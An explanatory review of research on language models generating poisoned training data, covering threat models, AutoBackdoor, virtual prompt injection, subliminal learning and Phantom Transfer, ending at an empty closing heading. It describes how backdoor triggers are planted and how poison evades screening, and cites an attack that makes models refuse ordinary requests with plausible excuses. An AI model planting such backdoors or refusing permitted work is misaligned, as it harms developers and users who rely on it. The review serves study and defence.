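# Language Models as Automated Generators of Poisoned Training Data

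## What data poisoning is and what a language model could add to it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker plants or alters examples so that a model trained on them behaves in some way the attacker wants. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace the poisoning of deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment in which researchers put digital stickers on training pictures of stop signs and so taught the model to misread them. For years a person or a short script made the poisoned examples, but a language model can now write, rewrite or select them. Such a model is the generator model, and the model trained on the result is the target model. Whether this makes poisoning more dangerous depends on what limited attackers before. If the hard part was getting examples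 into the training set, being able to generate better ones makes little difference.

A language model is trained in stages, and poisoned data can enter at any of them. In pre-training, the model is trained on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set, typically instructions paired with good answers, to turn the raw predictor into an assistant or a specialist. Developers then often train the model on human preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the raw web text as plentiful and low-quality, and the later sets as small and high-quality. Nobody can read all of the web text, and the later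 sets may draw on a large number of human participants. Some developers also keep updating a released model on users' conversations and ratings, which is called continual learning. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, considers poisoning plausible at every stage, though he calls such attacks "largely theoretical" in deployed language models.

Much of the research concerns backdoors, which are learned behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. In a harmless example from *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model recommends McDonald's whenever "fast food" comes up, whatever the user wanted. The attacker creates this backdoor by adding question-and-answer pairs about fast food to the training data, with answers that steer towards the brand. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that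 such answers become more probable, even for fast-food questions that were not in the training data. The model still answers questions about other topics, such as gardening, as it did before, so a tester who never mentions fast food finds nothing wrong. Early triggers were odd strings such as "cf", while later ones include a topic, a writing style or a type of sentence.

Poison can also work without a trigger. *AutoPoison*, the method in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a language model to write answers that promoted the same hamburger chain. The paper also describes an attack meant to make a model often decline ordinary requests and give plausible reasons.

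### Jailbreaks, retrieval and accidents

A jailbreak prompt can produce the same forbidden output as a poisoned model. NIST defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack that gets around restrictions on what a model may say. The attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it doesn't carry over to the next user. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) excludes prompt-only attacks for this reason. Jailbreak-tuning, by contrast, fine-tunes a model to comply with harmful requests when they are framed as a known jailbreak. It counts as poisoning because it changes the weights.

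Retrieval causes more confusion, because many chatbots look up web pages while they answer, and a misleading page can spoil an answer without having entered the training data. Hershkovitz includes such knowledge sources in his definition of data poisoning, while NIST classifies them separately, as resources that an attacker controls while the model is running. The narrower usage seems preferable here because the remedies differ. Removing the page fixes a retrieval problem at once but does not undo what a poisoned model has learned. The same page can be both retrieved and used in training, and a false answer from a chatbot with web search is not enough to establish which caused the error. Fendley and colleagues also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure or supplies a finished model that already contains the fault.

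Training data can also cause harm by accident. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that wants a politically balanced model for editing news but, through imperfect selection, trains it on articles that lean one way, so the model comes out biased. In the experiments of the fine-tuning survey by Li and colleagues, even purely benign samples could weaken an assistant's safety training. A model audit, which tests a trained model for planted behaviour before deployment, may find the behaviour in such cases but cannot establish a motive. The motive still matters to a defender, because an attacker may notice a new filter and change the poison, while an accidental skew stays the same.

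### How researchers measure an attack

Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the target model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. If a poisoned model recommends the brand in 180 of 200 answers to fast-food questions, the rate is 90%. But if the model already named the brand in 60 of those answers before it was poisoned, the poison accounts for only 60 percentage points. Bowen and colleagues therefore subtract each model's baseline score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards. The model also has to be tested on clean inputs, because one that recommends hamburgers even in reply to tax questions would score well on the trigger, but its poisoning would be obvious. Whether an open-ended answer counts as a success is a judgement, often made by another language model. Fendley and colleagues allow for partial success with a score between 0 and 1, so "90%" can be an average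 score in one paper and the share of successful answers in another.

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the training set. Bowen and colleagues used sets of 5,000 examples with rates of up to 2%, so their most heavily poisoned sets held 100 poisoned examples. In a set of 50,000, the same 100 examples would give a rate of only 0.2%, although the attacker would have done the same amount of work.

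For large models, it makes a great difference whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data predicts success. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted 250 documents in the pre-training data of models of several sizes. The backdoor worked both in the model with 600 million parameters, where these documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens, and in the one with 13 billion, where they made up only 0.00016%. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 0.1% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens would have been about 155,000 documents.

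Dataset screening, which means searching the training data for poison before training, is measured by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags by mistake. A true positive rate is close to meaningless without the false positive rate, because when poison is rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most flagged items are clean. Suppose a set of 10,000 examples contains 100 poisoned ones. A detector that flags 90 of those and 99 of the 9,900 clean examples has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, but more than half of what it flags is clean. The proportion of clean items among those flagged grows as poison gets rarer. With 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, the same detector would throw out about a million clean documents to catch 225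 poisoned ones.

### Four positions an attacker can hold

Most papers on poisoning assume that the attacker can already modify the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) criticized this assumption and asked how an attacker would get poisoned data into the set. The answer depends on who the attacker is, and nearly all the evidence concerns attackers in one of four positions.

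A customer of a fine-tuning service, who uploads data to train a model hosted by the provider, has the most control. The customer composes the entire dataset, sets the poisoning rate and can query the trained model as soon as it is ready, but usually has no access to the weights, the training code or the provider's checks on the data or the result. Often no third party is deceived. The customer wants a model that the provider's rules forbid, and any disguise only has to get past the provider's filters. NIST classes fine-tuning access as control over the model, but Bowen and colleagues treat it as data poisoning, which is reasonable as long as the customer can influence the model only through data.

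That condition is becoming less common. OpenAI, whose service many of the published tests used, has restricted self-serve fine-tuning and says new training jobs will end on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models, according to a company email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on its developer forum. Other companies still offer fine-tuning of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, for example, lets customers write the training loop for models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. These customers control more than the data and could train the same open model elsewhere, so a provider's screening protects less there than it did at OpenAI.

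A contributor to someone else's dataset, such as a crowdworker, an outside contractor or a volunteer who submits examples to a shared collection, controls only the wording of their own submissions. They do not control the rest of the set, whether the owner keeps their work, or when and how training happens. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) points out that well-known assistants learned from data from users, crowdworkers and the web, and reports attacks that succeeded with as few as one hundred examples. Those examples carried correct labels, so a reviewer who checked each answer for accuracy would have passed them. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practical feasibility of infiltrating contractors much less than that of manipulating the web.

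An attacker who publishes web pages controls what some addresses serve to a crawler, the program that collects pages for a dataset. In the threat model of Carlini and colleagues, the attacker can buy expired domains that are already on the dataset's list of addresses, or edit a Wikipedia article shortly before a scheduled copy, but cannot add or remove addresses or change the captions and labels that the dataset's maintainer has attached. Pages that are collected may still not be used for training, because developers filter and deduplicate what they crawl. The attacker has no say in this and usually cannot find out which pages were kept.

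Ordinary users whose chats or ratings feed later training have the least control of any attacker. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the user chooses the prompt and votes thumbs up or thumbs down, while the target model writes the response that enters the training data. The attacker can reward the wanted statement only if the model produces it at least some of the time. Because the target model writes the poison itself, the question of what a language model could add to the writing hardly arises, though a program could still automate the prompting and voting. The user also cannot control whether the provider trains on the conversation or how many honest votes accompany the false ones.

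### What automation might change

*AutoBackdoor* criticizes hand-made poison because it takes a lot of human effort, uses fixed triggers that are easy to detect, and lacks any mechanism for feedback. A generator model might therefore improve the cost and volume of poison, how well it is concealed, and how fast it adapts. These are separate claims, and a high attack success rate proves none of them. For example, Souly and colleagues used 250 documents that each joined a passage of ordinary text to a trigger and a run of random tokens, which a short script can produce for almost nothing. The attack worked on every model size without a generator model, even though any reader would notice the gibberish.

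To judge whether automation matters for cost and volume, one would compare the hours or money spent per successful attack by hand and by machine, at the same success rate. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant, which suggests that volume is less important. A determined person could write 250 documents by hand, though hardly anyone could write 155,000. Automation should probably matter more to an attacker who wants many different backdoors, or to one who publishes on the web and needs extra pages because they expect most to be filtered out. It could also matter for poison that needs long, competent answers, which take a person far longer to write than a string of nonsense.

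Testing whether a language model hides poison better than a human writer does requires running the same detector, at the same false positive rate, on machine-written and hand-written poison, and checking that the better-hidden version still works on the target. Fendley and colleagues warn that papers use "stealthiness" for several different things, including poison that is hard to spot, poison that makes up a small fraction of the data, and a poisoned model that performs normally on clean inputs. Fluent prose helps mainly with the first, and mainly against pointwise detection, which judges each example alone. A method that examines the whole dataset may still detect a cluster of two hundred well-written answers praising the same hamburger chain.

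Speed of adaptation is the hardest of the three to establish, because a single experiment against a fixed defence cannot show it. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence, so a test needs several rounds in which attacker and defender can respond to each other. In *AutoBackdoor*, an agent (a language model working through a task in steps) reviews its own poisoned examples for naturalness and rewrites the weak ones, for at most three rounds. This may well improve quality, but it does not test adaptation to a defence, because no defender is involved. How much an attacker could gain from fast rewriting also depends on how soon they learn whether the last attempt worked. An attacker using a fine-tuning service finds out when the training job ends. One who publishes poisoned web pages may wait months for the pages to be crawled and a new model trained, so it makes little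 difference whether the next batch takes an hour or a week to write.

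## Experiments in which a language model writes the poisoned examples

In the earliest automated attacks, people designed the scheme and a language model wrote the text. For AutoPoison, the 2023 method in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, the researchers picked a brand and wrote an instruction to mention it. A program added that instruction to ordinary questions from a public dataset and sent them to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model. The program then removed the instruction and stored each reply with the original question, so that a model trained on the pairs would mention the brand unasked.

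The paper includes an early comparison with hand-made poison, though a simple script produced that poison, not a careful writer. For the advertising attack, the script inserted "at McDonald's" at random points in existing answers. GPT-3.5-turbo's answers were more fluent, with a perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model) of 4.86, against 7.38 for the script's answers and 3.90 for the originals. The script's answers stayed closer to the questions and the original answers because it added only a phrase. For the attack that makes a model decline ordinary requests, the script attached the same apology to every question. Models trained on that apology gave fewer reasoned refusals as the poisoning rate rose, while AutoPoison's varied excuses carried over to new questions.

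AutoPoison also had more effect on what the target models wrote about the brand than the script that pastes in two words. Llama-2-chat-13B, a much smaller open model, did about as well as GPT-3.5-turbo as the generator, so an attacker would not have needed a leading model even then. But the script is a weak baseline, and the experiment doesn't show how AutoPoison would compare with a person who wrote the answers carefully.

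In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) had language models write both the questions and the answers. The attacker picks a topic and a hidden instruction, such as describing Joe Biden negatively. ChatGPT writes questions about the topic, and another OpenAI model answers each question with the hidden instruction added to the end. The poisoned examples contain only the original questions and the slanted answers.

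Yan and colleagues tested the virtual prompt attack on Alpaca, a model trained on 52,000 instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. With 520 poisoned examples, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 44.5%, and with only 52 it reached 40%. Using AutoPoison's method to make 520 examples raised it to only 10.5%. The same generator model wrote the answers in both cases, so the difference came from the questions, because AutoPoison drew them at random from the dataset and few would have concerned Biden. The virtual prompt attack was about as strong as it could get, since the generator model gave negative answers only 44% of the time when explicitly told to.

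Yan and colleagues defended against this attack by asking ChatGPT to rate the quality of every question-and-answer pair and dropping those with low scores, which removed most of the poisoned examples in most settings. They reasoned that the poisoned answers fit their questions badly because they respond to an instruction that is no longer there. The filter worked less well on slanted answers about abortion and positive ones about Biden.

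### How AutoBackdoor works

Li and colleagues published AutoBackdoor in November 2025. In it, the generator model also invents the trigger and launches the training run. A person still supplies the topic, the kind of trigger and the behaviour to plant. The generator first proposes an ordinary phrase that belongs to the topic, such as "fast food" in an attack that promotes McDonald's. It then writes questions that contain the phrase and answers that carry out the attack. It checks whether the phrase sits naturally in each question and whether the answer still suits the question, then keeps, rewrites or discards the pair. Finally, it fine-tunes the target model, choosing settings such as the learning rate.

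Li and colleagues tried this on three tasks. The first is the McDonald's recommendation. In the second, the target model has to falsely assert that McDonald's is a famous AI company. In the third, a model that reviews scientific papers has to recommend "strong accept" whenever a paper contains a certain sentence or passage of self-praise.

For the recommendation and false-claim tasks, the researchers mixed 10, 50, 100 or 200 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones from the Alpaca data. They report poisoning rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, but these are relative to the number of clean examples, and the highest rate is 16.7% of the whole training set. The absolute numbers are small, but most of the rates are much higher than the 1% that Yan and colleagues used.

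The baselines are four attacks with hand-made triggers. Two are versions of BadNets, which adds the nonsense word "BadMagic" to each question, either at a random position or at a fixed one. MTBA uses several trigger words. The fourth, named after virtual prompt injection (VPI), puts the words "Discussing OpenAI" in front of each question. This is much cruder than the original VPI attack by Yan and colleagues, which inserted no phrase and used the topic of the question as the trigger, much as AutoBackdoor does. The comparison therefore omits the older design that would have been hardest to beat at concealing its trigger.

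It also does not compare a human writer with a machine. In the examples that Li and colleagues print, one BadNets question repeats the AutoBackdoor question word for word and adds "BadMagic" at the end. The two differ only in their triggers, and a person could also have thought of AutoBackdoor's trigger, "fast food".

### Attack success

With 100 poisoned examples, AutoBackdoor made LLaMA-3.1 recommend McDonald's in 88.95% of tests, compared with 98.28% for the best hand-made baseline. The table gives the attack success rates with the same number of examples for all three open-weight target models.

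| Task and target model | BadNets, random position | BadNets, fixed position | VPI | MTBA | AutoBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 76.72% | 98.28% | 94.02% | 86.14% | 88.95% |
| Recommendation, Mistral-7B | 90.35% | 98.53% | 96.18% | 86.41% | 92.84% |
| Recommendation, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.23% | 92.31% | 76.21% | 84.60% | 82.46% |
| False claim, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 97.11% | 100% | 100% | 98.57% | 95.33% |
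| False claim, Mistral-7B | 96.08% | 100% | 100% | 96.08% | 100% |
| False claim, Qwen2.5-7B | 52.94% | 88.24% | 46.86% | 48.67% | 43.73% |

AutoBackdoor has the top score in only one of the six rows, in a three-way tie at 100%. Its average is 84%, about the same as three of the baselines and well below the 96% of BadNets with a fixed position. That gap is roughly as expected, since a nonsense word that appears nowhere else is an easy cue to learn. The paper states that AutoBackdoor outperformed VPI and MTBA on the false-claim task with Qwen2.5, but its reported score there is 43.73%, below both of them and the two BadNets attacks.

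Many of the differences in scores are too small to mean much. The researchers describe a test set of 50 questions, so a single answer is worth two percentage points, and the tables have no error bars. For example, they report that AutoBackdoor surpassed every baseline on LLaMA-3.1 with 10 poisoned examples, but it scored 60.67% and the best baseline scored 60.33%.

The recommendation scores also need to be corrected for how often the model named the brand before the attack. In a separate test, unpoisoned LLaMA-3.1 already named McDonald's in 33.44% of its answers about fast food. Ten poisoned examples therefore added about 27 percentage points, and a hundred added about 56. The same test covered Apple, Tesla, Nike and Starbucks, which started between 26% and 36% and rose above 91% after 200 poisoned examples. All five are famous brands that a model might well suggest anyway, but an unknown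 brand would not necessarily be harder to promote. In the AutoPoison experiments, a fictional brand had the largest effect.

The attack also worked on commercial models. The researchers uploaded the generated data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service by hand and measured the success rate on the recommendation task. It was 47.05% on GPT-4o-mini with 10 examples and 97.96% with 100. On GPT-4o, it was 99.85% with 200 examples. They report no hand-made baseline and no starting rate for either model, so these figures show that generated poison can work on a hosted model, but not that it works better than poison produced by a script.

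Peer review was much harder to attack. Li and colleagues collected 2,247 papers with their reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. When the model learned to review and learned the backdoor together, the attack hardly worked, even with half the data poisoned. When the model learned to review first, a one-sentence trigger succeeded in 8% of tests with 10% of the data poisoned and in 56% with half poisoned. Few attackers could supply half of a model's training data. The researchers suspect that a short trigger loses its influence in an input as long as a scientific paper. If so, the high scores on the other two tasks may depend partly on how short the questions are.

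### What a run costs

A complete run with 100 poisoned examples took about 21 minutes. It used 0.12 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, costing roughly $0.30, and $0.02 in fees for GPT-4o-mini, which wrote and reviewed the examples. The writing and reviewing took 12 of those minutes, or about seven seconds per example, which is faster than any person could write question-and-answer pairs.

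However, the paper doesn't measure how much work the hand-made attacks take. A script can add "BadMagic" to existing questions almost instantly, and writing a hundred short pairs by hand might take a day. AutoBackdoor therefore saves little work on a single backdoor, but it also handled several more topics without a redesign. With 200 poisoned examples per topic, it reached about 98% on medical misinformation, financial fraud and political bias.

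### Concealment

AutoBackdoor's clear advantage is that its poisoned questions look normal. GPT-4 rated how natural each attack's questions were on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means no visible trace of a trigger. AutoBackdoor scored 5.00 in every setting, while the two BadNets attacks scored about 2.0 and VPI and MTBA scored between 2.5 and 3.7. When asked whether a question contained a trigger, GPT-4 flagged nearly 100% of the BadNets questions, 40% to 70% of the VPI and MTBA questions, and only 5% to 8% of AutoBackdoor's.

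There are two reasons to discount the size of this gap. First, the scoring instructions gave GPT-4 one of the baseline triggers, "BadMagic", as an example of the odd words to look for. Second, the pipeline's own reviewer, GPT-4o-mini, had already removed or rewritten whatever it rated unnatural, and GPT-4, a related model from the same company, then applied much the same criteria. With this setup, a perfect score in every setting is close to what one would expect even if human readers, or a model from another developer, could still see something wrong.

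More importantly, GPT-4 rated only the questions. A question like "What are some popular fast food options for a quick meal?" contains nothing to detect, whoever wrote it. The poison is in the answer, which in the false-claim task calls a hamburger chain an AI company, an error hardly any reader would miss. Yan and colleagues filtered questions and answers together and caught most of their poison. Li and colleagues did not try such a filter, and they give no false positive rate for GPT-4. If GPT-4 also flags 5% of clean questions, a detection rate of 5% to 8% means that it cannot tell AutoBackdoor's questions from clean ones, which would be a stronger result than the one they report.

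It is also unclear how much the agent's self-review contributes. Li and colleagues compared three ways of organising the agent, including one in which a single model reasons step by step. Success ranged from 88.9% to 91.4%, and all three received the maximum score of 5.00 for naturalness. But they did not test the agent without self-review, so a single request for questions about fast food might have worked just as well.

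An ordinary phrase also has a disadvantage for the attacker. Only someone who knows about "BadMagic" is likely to type it, so a BadNets backdoor stays inactive until the attacker uses it. "Fast food" triggers the behaviour for anyone who types it, including testers. AutoBackdoor's poisoned examples are harder to spot in the dataset than those of BadNets, but the resulting behaviour is probably easier to notice in the finished model.

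### Removing the backdoor

Li and colleagues write that agent-made backdoors are harder to remove than hand-made ones. They tested four defences on LLaMA-3.1 after training it with 200 poisoned examples. The first fine-tunes the model further on 200 clean examples. Pruning sets the less important weights to zero. CleanGen compares the model's output with that of a reference model during generation and replaces suspicious words. CROW trains the model so that its internal state changes smoothly from layer to layer, on the theory that a trigger causes a sudden jump. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded.

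| Defence | Recommendation, hand-made triggers | Recommendation, AutoBackdoor | False claim, hand-made triggers | False claim, AutoBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7–98.7% | 96.3% | 98.2–100% | 98.3% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 70.5–78.7% | 73.5% | 74.1–79.0% | 68.8% |
| Pruning | 65.7–74.8% | 71.4% | 73.1–89.2% | 78.5% |
| CleanGen | 67.4–73.5% | 75.5% | 70.6–96.1% | 90.2% |
| CROW | 72.3–85.6% | 89.8% | 64.3–84.3% | 93.1% |

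Only the CROW results clearly support the claim. On both tasks, CROW did worse against AutoBackdoor than against any hand-made trigger, which makes sense if an ordinary phrase causes no jump for it to smooth out. Clean fine-tuning worked about as well against AutoBackdoor as against the hand-made triggers, and slightly better on the false-claim task. Pruning showed no difference between AutoBackdoor and the hand-made triggers, and CleanGen showed at most a slight one.

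Except in peer review, again, none of the four defences came close to removing any of the backdoors, even those with the silliest triggers. The backdoors survived mostly because the defences were weak, and who wrote the poisoned examples mattered little. In peer review, further fine-tuning on new clean reviews cut the attack's success rate to 0% at every poisoning rate, even where it had been 56%.

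### Successors in 2026

Later attacks use style instead of phrases as the trigger. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite ordinary instructions in an emotional tone, such as hostile or submissive, without changing the request. Because the tone is the trigger, no particular word or sentence pattern has to recur. At a poisoning rate of about 1% (364 examples in their instruction-following task), they report attack success rates above 98.25% on four models with about 7 billion parameters each.

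Automation saves more labour here than it does in AutoBackdoor. The rewriting model produced eight versions of each of 364 instructions, and a program kept the version closest in meaning to the original. Writing all 2,912 versions by hand would be very tedious. The backdoor survived word filters, a search for clusters of similar examples, and further training on clean data. A defence that compares the model's output with that of a clean reference model offered some protection, but it needs access to the model's internals and a trustworthy reference model for the same task. The style trigger, which Liu and colleagues treat as covert, may be hard to detect with software that looks for odd words, but a human reader would spot it more easily. One of their sample rewrites puts a request for proofreading in capital letters and adds swearing.

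*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) also uses writing style as the trigger, because inserted words and sentences often make a text read unnaturally. It explains how text in the trigger style could reach an application during normal operation, which most attack papers leave out.

Defenders can also use a generator model. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses a language model to generate likely triggers, which help remove the backdoor. Attack success stayed low at poisoning rates from 10% to 40%, but accuracy on clean inputs fell as the rate rose.

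### The missing comparison with human writers

No one seems to have independently replicated AutoBackdoor. No study appears to have compared human-written poison with model-written poison while keeping the trigger, the planted behaviour and the number of examples the same. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It kept all three fixed and varied only which questions carried the poison. Success rates ranged from 3% to 80% across three backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B.

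To find the strong sets, they trained a small language model on the results of real training runs to predict from a set's text how well it would work. They used the model to rank hundreds of thousands of candidate sets, then ran real tests on the most promising ones. With 1,500 training runs per backdoor, this method reached 77% on average, compared with 24% for sets picked at random. The researchers put the computing cost at $75 to $150 per backdoor, far more than AutoBackdoor's 32 cents but hardly prohibitive.

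The researchers also used language models to write the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote up to 51,500 new sets for each backdoor, but for all three backdoors its best sets were weaker than the best sets selected from an existing pool of questions. Questions that Claude wrote one at a time and the researchers later combined did much worse than those it wrote as a set. A generator trained by reinforcement learning, with predicted success as its reward, came closer to selection. It reached 64%, 71% and 65% on the three backdoors, against 67%, 88% and 62% for selection. On a much smaller target model, a generator rewarded for actual success did best, reaching 74% after about 6,500 training runs, while selection reached 68% after about 370.

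This experiment still does not compare people with language models. For two of the backdoors, the pool came from Alpaca, which a language model wrote, and for the third, Claude Opus 4.6 had written the questions by expanding an existing list. The planted answer was a fixed string, so skill in writing answers, where a language model should help most, made no difference. Muhamed and colleagues also did not test whether a screen or a human reader would notice the poison. Their results suggest that choosing examples using feedback from real training runs can matter more than having a model write new ones.

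AutoBackdoor's agent gets no such feedback on which examples work well together. It judges each example separately, by how natural it reads. In one of Muhamed and colleagues' experiments, the best set of four questions that they built step by step gave 76% success, while four copies of the single best question gave 0%. They deliberately used very few poisoned examples, between two and nine in the LLaMA tests, because the choice of examples matters most when there are few. It probably matters less with 100 or 200, but at AutoBackdoor's lowest dose of ten, chance in the selection of examples could easily decide which method performs better.

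## Experiments with poisoned data that looks harmless

A careful reader could find signs of all the attacks described so far, though sometimes only in the answers. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that training data can change a model's preferences even when the questions and answers are unrelated to those preferences. They were studying how models learn from each other's output, but other researchers have since used the effect in an attack.

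### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give a model, called the teacher, a hidden instruction saying that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. Afterwards the student names the cat as its favourite animal more often than before. Here the teacher is the generator model and the student is the target model.

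Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behaviour, not just harmless traits such as a fondness for cats. Live Science covered this result in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* after Nature published the study in April 2026. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had missed some meaningful references to the trait. Cloud replied, in Scientific American, that even the model that generated the numbers did no better than chance at matching them to a trait. Hickok's objection is stronger when the training data consists of words, which can hint at a subject without naming it.

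The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and the student started out as the same model. This limits an attacker, who would have to generate the poisoned data with the model that the victim was going to train.

### How numbers can carry a preference

Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed token entanglement as an explanation. In some models, making the word "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers, such as "087", more likely, and a prompt containing "087" can make the model favour owls. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four things such a link could mean. For example, two tokens may merely become likely together, or an internal state related to one may control the other, and evidence for the first doesn't establish the second. Entanglement can't be the whole explanation, because Schrodi and colleagues still found the effect after removing the entangled tokens.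 They traced it to the few places in a list where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different numbers.

This locates the signal but does not explain how a student turns it into a preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes the preference to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that can push a model's behaviour in a particular direction when added to its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The researchers ran a model on the same prompts with and without the instruction to love an animal, and took the average difference in activations as the teacher's vector. They then compared the trained student with the original model in the same way and found that the student had learned a closely aligned vector.

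They also tested whether the vector causes the effect. When they removed it from the teacher but kept the instruction, the data passed on almost none of the preference. When they added the vector without any instruction, the data did pass on the preference. This would explain why subliminal training fails for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, since adding their vectors directly to a model did not make it favour those animals either. It would also explain why the preference doesn't pass between different models, which represent the same concept differently. However, the vector doesn't account for the whole effect, because removing it from a trained student left part of the preference in place.

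Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. At one setting, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it.

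Data can carry a trait even when training a student on it fails to pass the trait on. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the instruction that would have made a dataset most probable. In theory, this is the instruction the teacher was given. Their method, SALVE, produced an instruction that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists. It could also recover the trait from data that had no effect on the student, and changing how they trained the student sometimes made such data transmit the trait.

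An attacker would also have trouble controlling exactly what the student learns. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a teacher instructed to hate cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. For the colour crimson, though, the teacher's attitude made a large difference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that traits similar to the teacher's also become more common in students, and often increase more than the teacher's own trait.

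### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) replaced the number lists with ordinary questions from the Alpaca data. The teacher received a hidden instruction to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and another to give very short answers. A keyword filter and a language-model judge then removed any answer that seemed to refer to the target. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the pro-UK teacher answered "A software intermediary."

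The researchers used Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as teachers. They trained four student models on the teachers' outputs and asked each one 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country". The table gives the share of answers that named the target. After training on clean short answers from the same teachers, the students named the target at most 2% of the time.

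| Target and teacher | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma-3-12B | OLMo-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism, Gemma-3 | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
| Catholicism, GPT-4.1 | 96% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Ronald Reagan, Gemma-3 | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
| Ronald Reagan, GPT-4.1 | 92% | 42% | 34% | 68% |
| United Kingdom, Gemma-3 | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |
| United Kingdom, GPT-4.1 | 90% | 62% | 10% | 28% |
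| Stalin, Gemma-3 | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |
| Stalin, GPT-4.1 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The transfer between families is the main advance over the original effect, which had almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on output from GPT-4o. Sharing a model still seems to help in some cases. For the three targets where GPT-4.1's data worked at all, it worked best on GPT-4.1 itself. Gemma-3's data showed no such pattern and was more effective overall, with an average of 51%, compared with 37% for GPT-4.1's. (The paper gives 51% as the average of all 32 runs, but its own tables put that at 44%.)

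GPT-4.1 failed to produce effective pro-Stalin data. The researchers suspect that a sufficiently aligned model won't adopt a Stalin-loving persona even when instructed to. If they are right, a generator's safety training offers some protection against this kind of poison. But an attacker could switch to a more compliant generator. Gemma-3's pro-Stalin data reached 65% on GPT-4.1 mini.

Results on other models and targets were just as uneven. With data from Gemma-3, the pro-Reagan attack reached 96% on Qwen3-14B and 74% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 6% on Gemma-4-12B, a newer model from the teacher's own family. The pro-Catholicism attack reached 12%, 40% and 38% on the same three models. In another test, the researchers tried to promote 30 public figures in three sizes of Gemma-3. More of the attacks had some effect on the largest model, where Neil Armstrong gained 54 percentage points, but 19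 of the 30 figures still gained less than 10 points there, and Isaac Newton lost 4. An attacker could not count on success with a particular target without first trying it on a similar model.

Draganov and colleagues also built a version with a trigger, in which the questions lean faintly towards Reagan, the answers lean faintly towards Catholicism, and half of the examples are clean. All four student models mentioned Catholicism more often when a question referred to Reagan than when it referred to an unrelated subject such as jazz. References to the United States also had some effect, so the trigger was not very precise. The attack worked much worse when the researchers reversed the two subjects.

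### Screening and paraphrasing the data

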